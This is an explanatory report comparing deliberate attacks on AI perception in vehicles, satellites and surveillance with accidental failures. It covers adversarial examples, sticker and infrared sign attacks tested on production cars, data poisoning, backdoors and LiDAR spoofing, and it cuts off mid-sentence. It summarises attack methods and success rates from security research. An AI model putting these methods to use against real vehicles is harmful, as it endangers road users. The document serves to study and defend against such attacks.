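# Security threats to AI in satellites, transport and surveillance, and how they differ from physical failures

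## How an attack differs from a breakdown

Artificial intelligence (AI) helps run satellites, road vehicles, traffic systems and surveillance networks. It interprets camera images, laser echoes and radio signals, and in some systems it also chooses what to do next. Such a system can go wrong through physical failure, an unintended malfunction caused by, for example, a worn part, radiation hitting a memory chip, fog or a power cut. It can also go wrong through an attack, a deliberate act meant to make the system misbehave, stop or serve someone other than its operator.

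An attack and a breakdown can look the same in their outcome. A car can run a stop sign because snow covers the sign or because somebody has stuck a printed pattern on it. Safety engineering developed mainly to deal with accidental causes like the snow. Its methods estimate how often parts break and bad conditions occur, and they treat both as matters of chance. That approach does not fit well when an opponent causes the failure deliberately.

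### What the AI does and where an attacker can reach it

Perception is the part of a system that turns sensor data into a description of the world. Control is the part that chooses and carries out actions. A self-driving car perceives with neural networks, which are models that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. They pick out pedestrians, lanes and traffic lights in camera images and in data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Control steers and brakes. In a traffic system, cameras and road detectors count vehicles, and a controller sets the signal timings. Surveillance is mostly perception. Software matches faces and number plates, and a person usually decides what to do next.

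Satellites make limited use of machine learning for both jobs. *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, a February 2026 survey by Shigol, Peled and colleagues, describes its use in recognizing objects, analyzing telemetry (the health readings a satellite sends down), steering radio beams and avoiding jamming (noise broadcast to block a signal). Most of these applications have run only in simulations or on testbeds, although the European Space Agency's Φ-Sat-1 ran image recognition in orbit. For now, telemetry models advise human operators and do not diagnose faults on their own.

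Anyone looking for the fault afterwards has to distinguish between perception and control. If an attacker deceives a car's perception system, the brakes and steering still work. The control system passes every self-test because it is responding correctly to false information about the car's surroundings.

An attacker can act in three places. The first is the scene or signal in front of the sensor, which an attacker can alter by putting a sticker on a road sign, aiming a laser at a LiDAR, or spoofing, which means sending a false signal that a receiver or sensor accepts as real. This requires no access to the system's computers. The second is the model and its training data, which an attacker usually has to reach before the system goes into service or when the model is retrained. The third is the ordinary software and networks around the model, which an attacker can break into using familiar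 methods of computer crime, such as stealing a password or exploiting an unpatched server.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) includes manipulation of models and their data in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but treats break-ins to the platforms that host them as a matter for traditional cybersecurity. The distinction matters because a break-in to a system that contains AI may have nothing to do with the AI. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, point out that someone who already controls a spacecraft's command computer has little reason to use subtle tricks against its models, because they can give the spacecraft orders directly.

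The literature also blurs the boundary between attack and accident. Shigol and colleagues list cosmic radiation under "hardware and physical attacks", next to deliberate fault injection with lasers. Both may well do the same damage to a memory cell, but radiation is not aimed at a target, so its risk has to be calculated differently.

### How engineers count failures

Aviation has some of the most explicit rules for physical failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, sets lower frequency limits for more severe failures. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people, and once in a billion for a catastrophe, normally the loss of the aircraft. Each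 figure is an average, calculated as the number of failures engineers expect over the whole life of every aircraft of that type, divided by their total flight hours.

Few single components come anywhere near one in a billion. Designers get there through redundancy, which means providing more than one independent way to do the same job. Suppose a vehicle has two channels, each able to bring it safely to a stop, and each fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000 in any given hour. If the channels are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

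1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000,

or 1 in 100 million. Two mediocre parts make one very good system.

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent components at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, give the example of two pressure sensors that share a tap and both fail when solids plug it. They attribute such a failure to a root cause (the solids) and a coupling factor (the shared tap). Shared software, design, location and maintenance crews are also coupling factors.

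The usual way to put this into numbers is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits the failure rate λ of a channel into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here β is the fraction of a channel's failures that have a common cause. If β is 5%, the shared part of the example is 0.05 × 1/10,000, or 5 in a million per hour. The chance that both channels fail independently adds less than 1 in 100 million. The pair is therefore about 500 times more likely to fail than in the first calculation. A third identical channel would not help, since the model assumes that a common cause takes out every channel.

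Five per cent is an ordinary value for β. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and between 0.5% and 5% for the computers that process their signals. An engineer gets the value by answering 37 questions about design, analysis, staff and environment. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary and are unexplained, so the 5 in a million depends a good deal on judgement. The FAA is stricter in one respect. It counts any set of failures that a manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

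### The same calculation with an attacker in it

Now suppose an attacker targets the two channels once in 100,000 hours and defeats both in half of the attempts. The rate is 1/100,000 × 1/2, or 5 in a million per hour. By this calculation, the attacker poses the same risk as the plugged tap.

However, making each channel ten times more reliable would lower the common-cause figure to 5 in 10 million but leave the attack figure unchanged, because the attack does not depend on parts wearing out.

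The rate of failure from attacks can also change when the vehicle has not. Once people know that the method works, attempts may come once in 1,000 hours instead of once in 100,000. At the same success rate, the pair of channels would then fail at 5 in 10,000 per hour, five times the rate at which a single channel fails by accident. A million hours of service without incident are good evidence that a fleet's bearings are reliable, but they show only that no attack has succeeded yet, perhaps because nobody has tried.

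This is one reason the FAA guidance can account for lightning and bird strikes but leave sabotage out of its definition of an external event. Security analysts still rank threats. Shigol and colleagues, for instance, score attacks on satellites by how feasible they are, what access they need and how much they would harm the mission, using success rates from published experiments. These scores allow threats to be compared, but they can't be combined like failure rates to calculate how likely a design is to fail, and they go out of date when someone publishes a better attack.

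### Adversarial examples as a search

Machine learning introduces its own weakness, the adversarial example, which is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. To make one, the attacker searches for the small change that most increases the model's error.

The search borrows the machinery of training. To train an image classifier, an algorithm computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is about a picture, and then adjusts the model's internal parameters to bring the loss down. An attacker who knows the model can leave the parameters alone and adjust the picture to push the loss up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

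η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

In this formula, x is the picture, y the correct answer, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the loss. The sign function keeps this direction and discards the gradient's size. The number ε is the most any pixel may change, and η is the resulting pattern, which the attacker adds to the picture. Computing η takes only one pass through the network.

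With ε set to 0.007, about the smallest change in brightness that an ordinary image file can record, the method changed how GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time, classified a photograph. In a test on handwritten digits, with much larger changes that still left the digits readable, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The researchers edited the image files directly, so they did not have to put anything in front of a camera.

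A linear model shows most clearly why such small changes do so much, even though cameras produce small errors all the time. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and decides by whether the total is above or below a threshold. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and every pixel is changed by 0.01.

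An attacker brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the others, so that every change pushes the total the same way. The score moves by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

Random noise of the same size brightens and darkens pixels without regard to the weights, so most of the contributions cancel. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of pixels, and the score moves by about

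√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01.

The chosen change is a hundred times as effective as the noise, although it changes no pixel by more than the noise did. Noise would be as effective only if all 10,000 of its random signs happened to match those of the chosen change, and the odds against that run to more than 3,000 digits.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers in general withstand random noise better than chosen changes, by a factor that grows as the square root of the number of inputs. For 10,000 pixels, the theorem guarantees that random noise about 31 times as large as the smallest successful attack causes an error at most one time in a hundred. Real vision models are not linear, but *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) derives bounds showing that nonlinear classifiers also withstand random noise far better than chosen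 changes, as long as the boundary between two classes does not curve too sharply.

Linearity may not explain the weakness of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks behave almost linearly around any given image, and that this is the main cause. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this from a direct test, in which the network behaved less linearly in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. NIST mentions another possible cause, that models rely on image features that mean nothing to human eyes. The linear example still describes linear models correctly and helps show how tiny changes add up. For deep networks, the gap between the effects of chosen and random changes is better established than any one explanation of it.

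Fog, glare and dirt on the lens alter neighbouring pixels together, so they are not random noise in the theorem's sense. They can badly mislead a vision model on their own, but unlike an attack, they are not designed to line up with the model's weights.

This matters for safety testing because preparing a network for random noise may not protect it from an attacker who searches for inputs it will misclassify. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by training networks on digits with random noise added, roughly what an engineer would do to prepare for a poor sensor. Those networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial digits, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network without such training. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

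### Patches, transfer, poisoning and backdoors

An attacker in the street cannot edit every pixel a camera records, but they can place an adversarial patch in the scene, which is a printed pattern meant to make a vision model miss or misread something. The patch covers a small area, but its pattern can be as bold as the attacker likes. In the linear example, if a patch covered 100 of the 10,000 pixels and each could change across the full range of brightness, the score would shift by 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1, as much as it would from an invisible change to the whole image. NIST describes printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition and black and white stickers that misled a road sign classifier, though success against a classifier in a laboratory does not establish that the same attack would work on a car on the market.

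A pattern that fools a model from one position may fail from a slightly different one. Attackers therefore use a technique called "expectation over transformation". At each step of the search for a pattern, they simulate the scene at many distances and angles and in different lighting, and keep the changes that raise the model's average error. Object detectors, which locate things as well as name them, are harder to fool than plain classifiers because the pattern has to work against many candidate boxes of different sizes around the same object.

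An attacker can target a model without knowing its parameters or other inner workings. This is called a black-box attack, while an attack that uses such knowledge is called a white-box attack. A black-box attacker who can submit inputs to the model and see its answers can search for inputs that work, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

A transfer attack can work without the queries. The attacker designs an adversarial example on a substitute model, then uses it against the real one without knowing its inner workings. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. When Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits on one network and tested them on another, the second network misclassified 40.9% of them, and the rate was 19.6% when the networks' roles were swapped. Transfer can therefore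 weaken a standard remedy for common-cause failure, which is to use redundant channels with different hardware and software. One adversarial pattern may defeat two vision models from different suppliers because both have learned the same task.

Poisoning means corrupting the data or updates from which a model learns. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, and routine accuracy checks usually catch it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers for a few chosen inputs without changing its overall accuracy. The NIST taxonomy describes a case in which an attacker can exploit a precaution against wear. Factories use learned detectors to spot tampering with their control systems, and operators retrain these detectors regularly because sensor readings drift as a plant ages. An attacker who feeds in false readings during retraining can teach the detector to accept them as normal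 drift, so that it misses the real attack later.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model or program and activates with a chosen trigger. In BadNets, a 2017 demonstration, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Later experiments used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. The nearest physical counterpart is what the FAA calls a latent failure, a fault that nobody detects when it occurs, such as a failed backup valve. Engineers test for latent failures often enough that none can last long. A backdoored model, however, passes its tests no matter how often they are run, unless one happens to include the trigger.

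### What an attacker adds

Fail-safe design relies on hazards being unlikely to coincide. The FAA asks manufacturers to consider combinations of aggravating conditions only where they expect those conditions to occur together, which is sensible for weather and wear. But an attacker can make hazards coincide. Someone with an adversarial patch can wait for dusk, choose the junction with the worst sightlines, or strike while the backup system is down for maintenance. A hazard that is rare on average across all roads and hours can therefore be close to certain at the place and time the attacker chooses.

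Attackers also benefit from repetition. When a part breaks, a mechanic replaces it, and the new part is about as likely to fail as the old one was. An attacker whose attempt fails often loses little and can try again. If attempts are independent, a method that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300. After one success, the attacker knows what to repeat and can target every vehicle that uses the same model. NIST recounts that in the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

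Attackers also adapt, and published defences have a poor record against those who do. One pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Another group broke thirteen defences with attacks tailored to them, and urged researchers to test every new defence this way, not only against well-known attacks. Adversarial training has held up better, but it takes more computing time and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Defenders can adapt too. A software update may fix a vulnerability across a whole fleet overnight, whereas a worn bearing has to be replaced on each machine. Many real attackers don't need mathematical methods to create adversarial examples. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

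An attack can also be harder to detect than a breakdown. A broken sensor usually goes silent or sends noise or impossible readings, and monitoring systems look for these signs. An attacker has good reason to avoid them. False data can be consistent enough to pass a fault check, for example when a forger imitates several navigation satellites at once. A model's confidence also gives little warning, as the 97.6% confidence on wrongly classified digits suggests. The evidence may not last either. An investigator who takes a crashed car apart will find the camera, computer and brakes in working order, and by then somebody may have peeled the sticker off the sign.

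## Altered traffic signs tested on production cars

Many new cars have a forward-facing camera and a neural network that detects stop signs and speed limits and displays them on the dashboard. In some cars, the detected speed limit can also set the cruise control. Since 2017, researchers have tried to cause errors in such networks with stickers and posters, mostly using networks they had built or downloaded. Far fewer tests have used production cars. Those tests suggest that hiding a real sign from a car is harder than the laboratory work implied, while getting a car to detect a sign that isn't there may be easier.

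### From the laboratory to the road

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known early attack. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and shaped them to look like graffiti because drivers tend to ignore it. One classifier identified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. Stickers made for a second classifier worked in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames.

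The team had built both classifiers, knew how they worked and gave them images already cropped to the sign. Fortune (2017) reported the team's caveat that the stickers would probably fail against real self-driving cars unless someone adapted them.

One reason for caution is that a car needs an object detector, not just a classifier. Lu and colleagues tested altered stop signs on standard detectors and found that the signs did not fool them (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). Eykholt's group then extended its method to YOLO, a widely used detector.

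The security company McAfee tested altered traffic signs on real cars, in work that became public in early 2020. Its researchers used their own classifier to design stickers for the signs, then tried them on two 2016 Tesla models with cameras from the supplier Mobileye. The cameras read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then reduced the number of stickers and found that one short strip of black tape was enough to cause the error. With an early version of Tesla's cruise control switched on, the car began to speed up towards 85 mph, and the testers braked. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera did not misread the sign, although McAfee called its testing of that car very limited.

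In a demonstration described in Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above*, a drone projected a fake sign near a Renault Captur. The car's Mobileye unit indicated to the driver that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h. The unit only informs the driver and cannot accelerate the car.

These tests proved that real products could misread a sign, but each covered one supplier's camera, so they could not show how common the weakness was.

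### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three previously published attacks on four vehicle models from leading US brands. They presented the study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in 2025. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five models, including one they had not tested.

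Wang and colleagues used three hiding attacks, which are meant to make the car miss a sign that is there: RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues; SIB, from 2019; and FTE, from 2022. All three had already worked in the physical world as black-box attacks. According to the University of Maryland, FTE's designers targeted detectors that process streaming video, in which a sign's position and image quality keep changing.

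Since the software in the cars was secret, the team designed its patterns on two substitute models and relied on them also working on the cars. The substitutes were YOLO v5, which finds and names objects in a single step, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. The signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit. Testing both signs on all four cars, with three attacks and two substitutes, would make 48 combinations. The team tested 30. Not every car reads both signs, and five sign-reading functions across the four cars would give 30 combinations.

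The researchers ran each combination three times, driving towards the altered sign at 5 mph and watching the car's display. The attack failed if the display showed the correct sign.

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and both worked every time. In the papers that introduced the three attacks, the average success rate against unfamiliar models was 51.6%.

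The low average hides large differences between the cars. An attacker who had never seen the vulnerable car's software could reliably hide a stop sign from it, but the same patterns had no effect on the other cars. The FTE researchers had earlier reported success against a commercial system. After testing several cars, Wang and colleagues concluded that this result did not generalize to other vehicles.

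Three runs per combination are too few to rule out an attack that works only some of the time. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight, so a few of the 28 unsuccessful combinations may work occasionally. It is very unlikely that many do, because at least one of the 84 runs would then probably have succeeded.

### A stop sign remembered for a minute

Wang and colleagues found a feature, which they call spatial memorization, that may explain part of the gap. Once a car with this feature detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past that position. When the researchers showed a car a stop sign for one second, hid it and waited a minute, the car still had the sign in memory. Three of the four cars behaved this way.

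Remembering signs is sensible for ordinary driving, because a stop sign still applies when a truck moves in front of it, but it also changes what an attacker has to achieve. Researchers had usually measured success as the share of video frames in which the model got the sign wrong. By that measure, an attack that never works on the first half of the approach and always works on the second half scores 50%. If the attack is meant to hide a stop sign, it fails every time, because the car has stored the real sign before the attack starts to work. An attack meant to invent a sign succeeds every time, since the car stores the false sign on the second half.

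To generalize this, let n be the number of moments during the approach at which a detection would enter the car's memory. Suppose that the attack succeeds at each moment with probability q, and that the moments are independent. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed at all n moments:

P(hide) = q × q × … × q = qⁿ.

To invent a sign, it has to succeed only once. It fails at any one moment with probability 1 − q and at all of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

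P(invent) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With ten moments, the results are as follows.

| Success at each moment (q) | Hiding a real sign | Inventing a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 35% | all but 1 in 10 billion |

An attack with a q of 0.5 would therefore almost never hide a sign but would almost always invent one. To succeed on half of all approaches, an attacker would need a q of about 0.93 to hide a sign but only about 0.07 to invent one.

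When Wang and colleagues rescored published hiding attacks to account for the systems' memory, the success rate of white-box attacks fell from about 56% to about 7%, and the rate for transfer attacks was about 13%. Some refinements that had seemed to raise an attack's success rate by more than 20 percentage points added about one point against a system with memory.

The number n depends on speed. In the researchers' model, a car travelling at speed v needs a minimum time t to memorize a sign, so each opportunity takes up a distance of v × t. If the sign is visible over a distance d, then n is about d/(v × t). If d is 30 metres and t is, for illustration, half a second, the car has about 27 opportunities at 5 mph and three at 45 mph. If q is 0.9, hiding succeeds on about 6% of approaches at the lower speed and 73% at the higher one. The slow driving in the NDSS tests may therefore have made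 the signs harder to hide, and the 6.67% may be too low for ordinary traffic. But motion blur and vibration at higher speeds could spoil the pattern and lower q.

The weakest assumption is that the moments are independent. Sunlight, print quality and viewing angle change little from one moment to the next, so a patch that works now will probably work a tenth of a second later. In the extreme case, a patch works at all ten moments on half of the approaches and at none on the others. q is still 0.5, but hiding a sign and inventing one each succeed half the time. Real approaches probably lie between this case and the figures in the table, so hiding is easier than the formula gives and inventing is somewhat harder.

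The value of q also changes as the car gets closer. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers drove a test vehicle towards an altered stop sign from 50 metres away, and the sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres. In an outdoor test in *AdROD* (2026), a camera on a vehicle approached a stop sign with a patch from 20 metres, and the attack took effect on an unprotected detector only from frame 126. A car with sign memory would have remembered the sign if it had recognized it at any earlier point, so the success of a hiding attack depends on the distance at which the patch works worst.

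Memory is only one reason an attack can fool a model without affecting the vehicle. Self-driving software also tracks objects from frame to frame, plans a path and checks its own actions against the plan. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a model miss more than 70% of its targets had no effect on the complete driving system.

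### How far the NDSS results reach

The team tested on sunny afternoons between 1 pm and 4 pm, so the results give little evidence about dusk, rain or headlights. The cars were 2023 and 2024 models, and manufacturers may have changed the software since. Although the team tested only four models, the systems in the study account for at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The tests used dashboard readings to establish whether the car recognized the sign, but did not establish whether it would have stopped.

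The university's announcement was more alarming than the study's measurements. UC Irvine (2025) stated that stickers "can confuse self-driving vehicles, causing unpredictable and possibly hazardous operations", and mentioned Waymo's robotaxis and Tesla's Autopilot. The study tested the sign-reading functions of four unnamed consumer models, and 28 of its 30 attack combinations failed. In the same announcement, lead author Ningfei Wang said more cautiously that memory makes hiding a sign harder but faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected." The tests on the cars had mostly measured hiding, so the claim about faking was based mainly on the analysis of memory.

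### Fake signs on production cars

In a later study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like street art or advertising to people but like a traffic sign to a camera. In road tests, they tried the pictures on the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands. The false signs were a 5 km/h speed limit and, on one of the cars, a warning about children crossing.

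The researchers drove past each picture ten times, with it either straight ahead or off to the side, while an observer in the back seat watched the displays. After every run they moved the car away to clear its memory. The displays showed the false sign in 97% of runs. The picture does not need to be near a real sign and could be on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could make an automated car brake hard in front of following traffic.

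The contrast between 97% and 6.67% fits the formulas, but memory cannot explain all of it. The cars, the signs and the method of attack all differed between the two studies. The newer attack is also more effective: in simulated tests, eight detectors identified the new pictures as stop signs 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB. The studies share two authors, Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, so the second is not an independent check on the first. The second study also covered only two commercial systems and two types of sign.

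Its night-time results show the effect of memory more directly. The fake stop sign fooled a research detector in only 47.8% of cases, least often at long range, but Ma and colleagues calculated that a system with memory would still accept it every time. They also ran a complete driving system in a simulator, where the car stopped for the fake sign in all ten runs but never for the older fakes. The detector recognized SIB's picture only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the decision, but recognized the new one from 30 metres.

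Of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures were real signs, compared with 90% for a genuine sign, and 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life. A driver might well notice something odd without realizing that the car was responding to it as a traffic sign.

Most other recent work has used research models. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested altered signs printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a defence against RP2 patches on a real 35 mph sign. Four models each classified the sign at four distances. They read it correctly in 6 of the 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 with protective training. The camera was never more than 4.58 metres from the sign. The patches had not been designed against the protected models, so an attacker who targeted those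 models might do better.

Attackers can use near-infrared light instead of stickers, because many car cameras detect it and people cannot see it. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected infrared patterns onto signs and reported success rates of up to 100%, including from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, built an infrared display that an attacker can switch on remotely, and tested it on 12 machine-learning models at distances of up to 20 metres. The display suits dawn and night, when cameras use longer exposures. A filter that blocks infrared would stop both attacks, but manufacturers often leave it out because it adds cost and makes the camera worse in the dark.

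### Faded, dirty and vandalised signs

Sun, mud, snow and ordinary graffiti also make signs hard to read. The closest thing to a direct comparison with deliberate attacks is a laboratory test in which McAfee researchers covered part of a sign and put stickers in random places. Their classifier still named the sign correctly, although stickers in chosen places fooled it. This agrees with the gap between random and chosen changes in the previous section, but the test was a demonstration on one classifier and gives no failure rate.

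The strip of tape that made the 2016 Teslas misread a sign took careful work to find, but designing it did not require a computer. Ordinary vandalism or a scrape of dark paint could realistically have caused the same error in that camera. *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a digital study in which imitations of shadows, patches of light and obstructions fooled sign classifiers. An attacker chose where those shadows fell, so the result does not show how often real shadows cause errors. It does mean that an investigator may be unable to tell from the picture whether an error was caused by an attack or by chance.

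Adversarial signs can be harder to notice than worn ones. A badly faded sign is hard for every driver to read, so someone is likely to report it and the road authority can replace it. A patch may affect only one model of car, as in the NDSS tests, and leave the sign legible to people, so an inspector checking its legibility would pass it. With the infrared display of Kühr and colleagues, the attacker could also switch the pattern off before the inspector arrived.

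Two common safeguards, sign memory and map data, do not help equally against all these problems.

| Problem | Sign memory | Map data |
|---|---|---|
| Glare or a truck briefly blocks a real sign | Helps after one clear reading | Helps if the sign is on the map |
| A sign is too faded to read at any distance | Does not help | Helps if the sign is on the map |
| A patch hides a real sign | Helps unless the patch works throughout the approach | Helps if the sign is on the map |
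| A pattern invents a sign | Preserves the error | Helps only if the car trusts the map over its camera |

After the tape test, Mobileye said in a reply printed by Fortune (2020) that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone and would use crowdsourced mapping, among other things, to support the camera. Maps are a good backup when a sign is missing, whatever the cause, because paint and stickers do not alter a stored map.

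Map data is a weaker defence against a fake sign. Zimmer and colleagues argue that it is often missing or out of date for new roads and construction zones. A car that always used the map's limit over the camera's would ignore a genuine temporary limit at roadworks. They also expect that a car would probably brake if its camera read 20 km/h where the map gave 80.

Braking is a reasonable response to an accidental disagreement, and obeying the lower of two limits would have kept the Teslas from accelerating towards 85 mph. But that rule would not protect a car from a fake 5 km/h sign on a motorway, where slowing down is dangerous and is what the attacker wants. A car could reject limits that make no sense for the type of road, but an attacker who knew how it decided could choose a limit it would only just accept.

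Crowdsourced maps may also share the camera's weakness. If the cars that update the map use the same recognition model, they could all misread the same altered sign, and their matching reports would put the camera's error into the map. A map from surveyors or road authorities would avoid this problem but would take longer to include new signs.

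## Laser attacks on a self-driving vehicle's LiDAR

A LiDAR measures the distance to surfaces, not their colour or markings, so stickers that fool a camera barely affect it. An attacker can mislead it with laser light instead. On a closed test road, researchers used lasers to hide a pedestrian from the LiDAR of a car travelling at 60 km/h. In a separate low-speed test, they made a software-controlled vehicle hit a mock car.

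### How pulses become a cloud of points

A LiDAR fires a short pulse of infrared light in a known direction and times the echo. If the echo takes a time t to return, the distance to the surface is

d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light. The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) puts the surface 30 metres away, and each nanosecond of error shifts it by 15 centimetres. The distance and the direction together give one point in space. By repeating the measurement in thousands of directions, often ten times a second, the LiDAR builds up a point cloud, in which software then looks for cars and pedestrians.

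The receiver accepts any light of the right wavelength that arrives during its short measuring window, and it usually treats the strongest peak as the echo. A real echo is weak because most surfaces scatter the pulse in all directions. A laser pulse aimed straight at the receiver can easily be stronger, and its arrival time then sets the measured distance. A false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires produces a point at 15 metres, regardless of what is there.

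To add an object, an attacker has to put many false points in the right places, which means predicting when the LiDAR will fire in each direction. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number of false points an attacker could add rose from about 10 in 2017 to more than 6,000 in its own tests. It also found that an attacker could draw a chosen shape on only one of nine LiDARs, the older Velodyne VLP-16. Earlier researchers had mostly attacked that model and missed this limit.

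Removing an object takes less precision than faking one. The attacker floods the receiver with rapid pulses, and the LiDAR records one of them as the echo in each direction, so the points that would have shown a pedestrian scatter to random distances. This is closer to jamming than to spoofing, the term researchers often use, because the false pulses mask the real echo without imitating an object.

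Both kinds of attack corrupt the measurement before any AI model receives it, so even a perfect detector could not find a pedestrian whose points an attack has removed.

### Road tests and a collision

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues at the NDSS symposium in 2025, reported a roadside device that automatically tracked a moving LiDAR from about 110 metres away. Earlier tests on moving vehicles had reached only 5 km/h, and none had worked from more than 15 metres away. Aiming is difficult at longer range because a one-degree error moves the beam by about 1.7 metres at 100 metres.

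The team tested the flooding attack on a private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian, who stood two metres to the side of the lane for safety. The team made four runs at each of six speeds. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software every time when the car was 70 to 30 metres away, and 96% of the time when it was 30 to 20 metres away. Without the attack, the software always found the pedestrian between 40 and 10 metres, so the attack caused the misses within 40 metres.

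The 20-metre mark matters because a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about that distance to brake to a stop, not counting reaction time. At that speed it covers almost 17 metres a second, so a system that took half a second to react would have to detect the pedestrian at about 28 metres, where the attack still worked almost every time.

To see how an attack would change a vehicle's behaviour, the team used a development vehicle run by Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car. When the attack hid the mock car from the vehicle's LiDAR, the vehicle drove into it. In another test, the attack added a false wall, and the vehicle stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

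| | Tests at speed | Tests with driving software |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 60 km/h | 5 km/h when hiding an object, 15 km/h when adding one |
| Driver | A person | Autoware |
| LiDAR in the hiding test | Livox Horizon, a recent model | Velodyne VLP-32c, an older model |
| What the team measured | Whether detection software missed a pedestrian | Whether the vehicle hit a mock car or stopped for a false wall |

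The researchers could not test a software-driven vehicle at 60 km/h in their facilities, but they consider a crash at speed very likely. That inference is reasonable for a vehicle like theirs, which found obstacles by grouping neighbouring LiDAR points, a conventional method that does not use a neural network. It is less certain for commercial robotaxis, which may have undisclosed protections. The researchers also built their tracking device for straight, flat roads and a LiDAR at a known height.

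### A remedy for interference becomes a defence

LiDARs on the same road can pick up each other's pulses. Manufacturers developed two countermeasures to this interference, and both also hinder attackers.

Timing randomisation varies when the LiDAR fires, so pulses from another LiDAR produce points at changing distances instead of a steady false object. It also disrupts an attacker's attempt to draw a shape, because a pulse that arrives 20 nanoseconds early or late produces a point three metres off. Randomisation is not a complete defence. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024), attacks can still succeed more than 35% of the time against industry-grade detectors. Randomisation also does little against flooding, which does not depend on the LiDAR's timing.

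Pulse fingerprinting checks whether a pulse came from the LiDAR itself. The LiDAR sends two pulses for each measurement, varies the interval between them, and accepts only echoes with the same interval. A stray pulse from another LiDAR is unlikely to arrive at the right moment to match, but an attacker can improve the odds by sending pulses closer together. Suppose the receiver tolerates an error of T in the interval and the attack pulses are a time A apart. In the simple model that Sato and colleagues use, the chance of a match is

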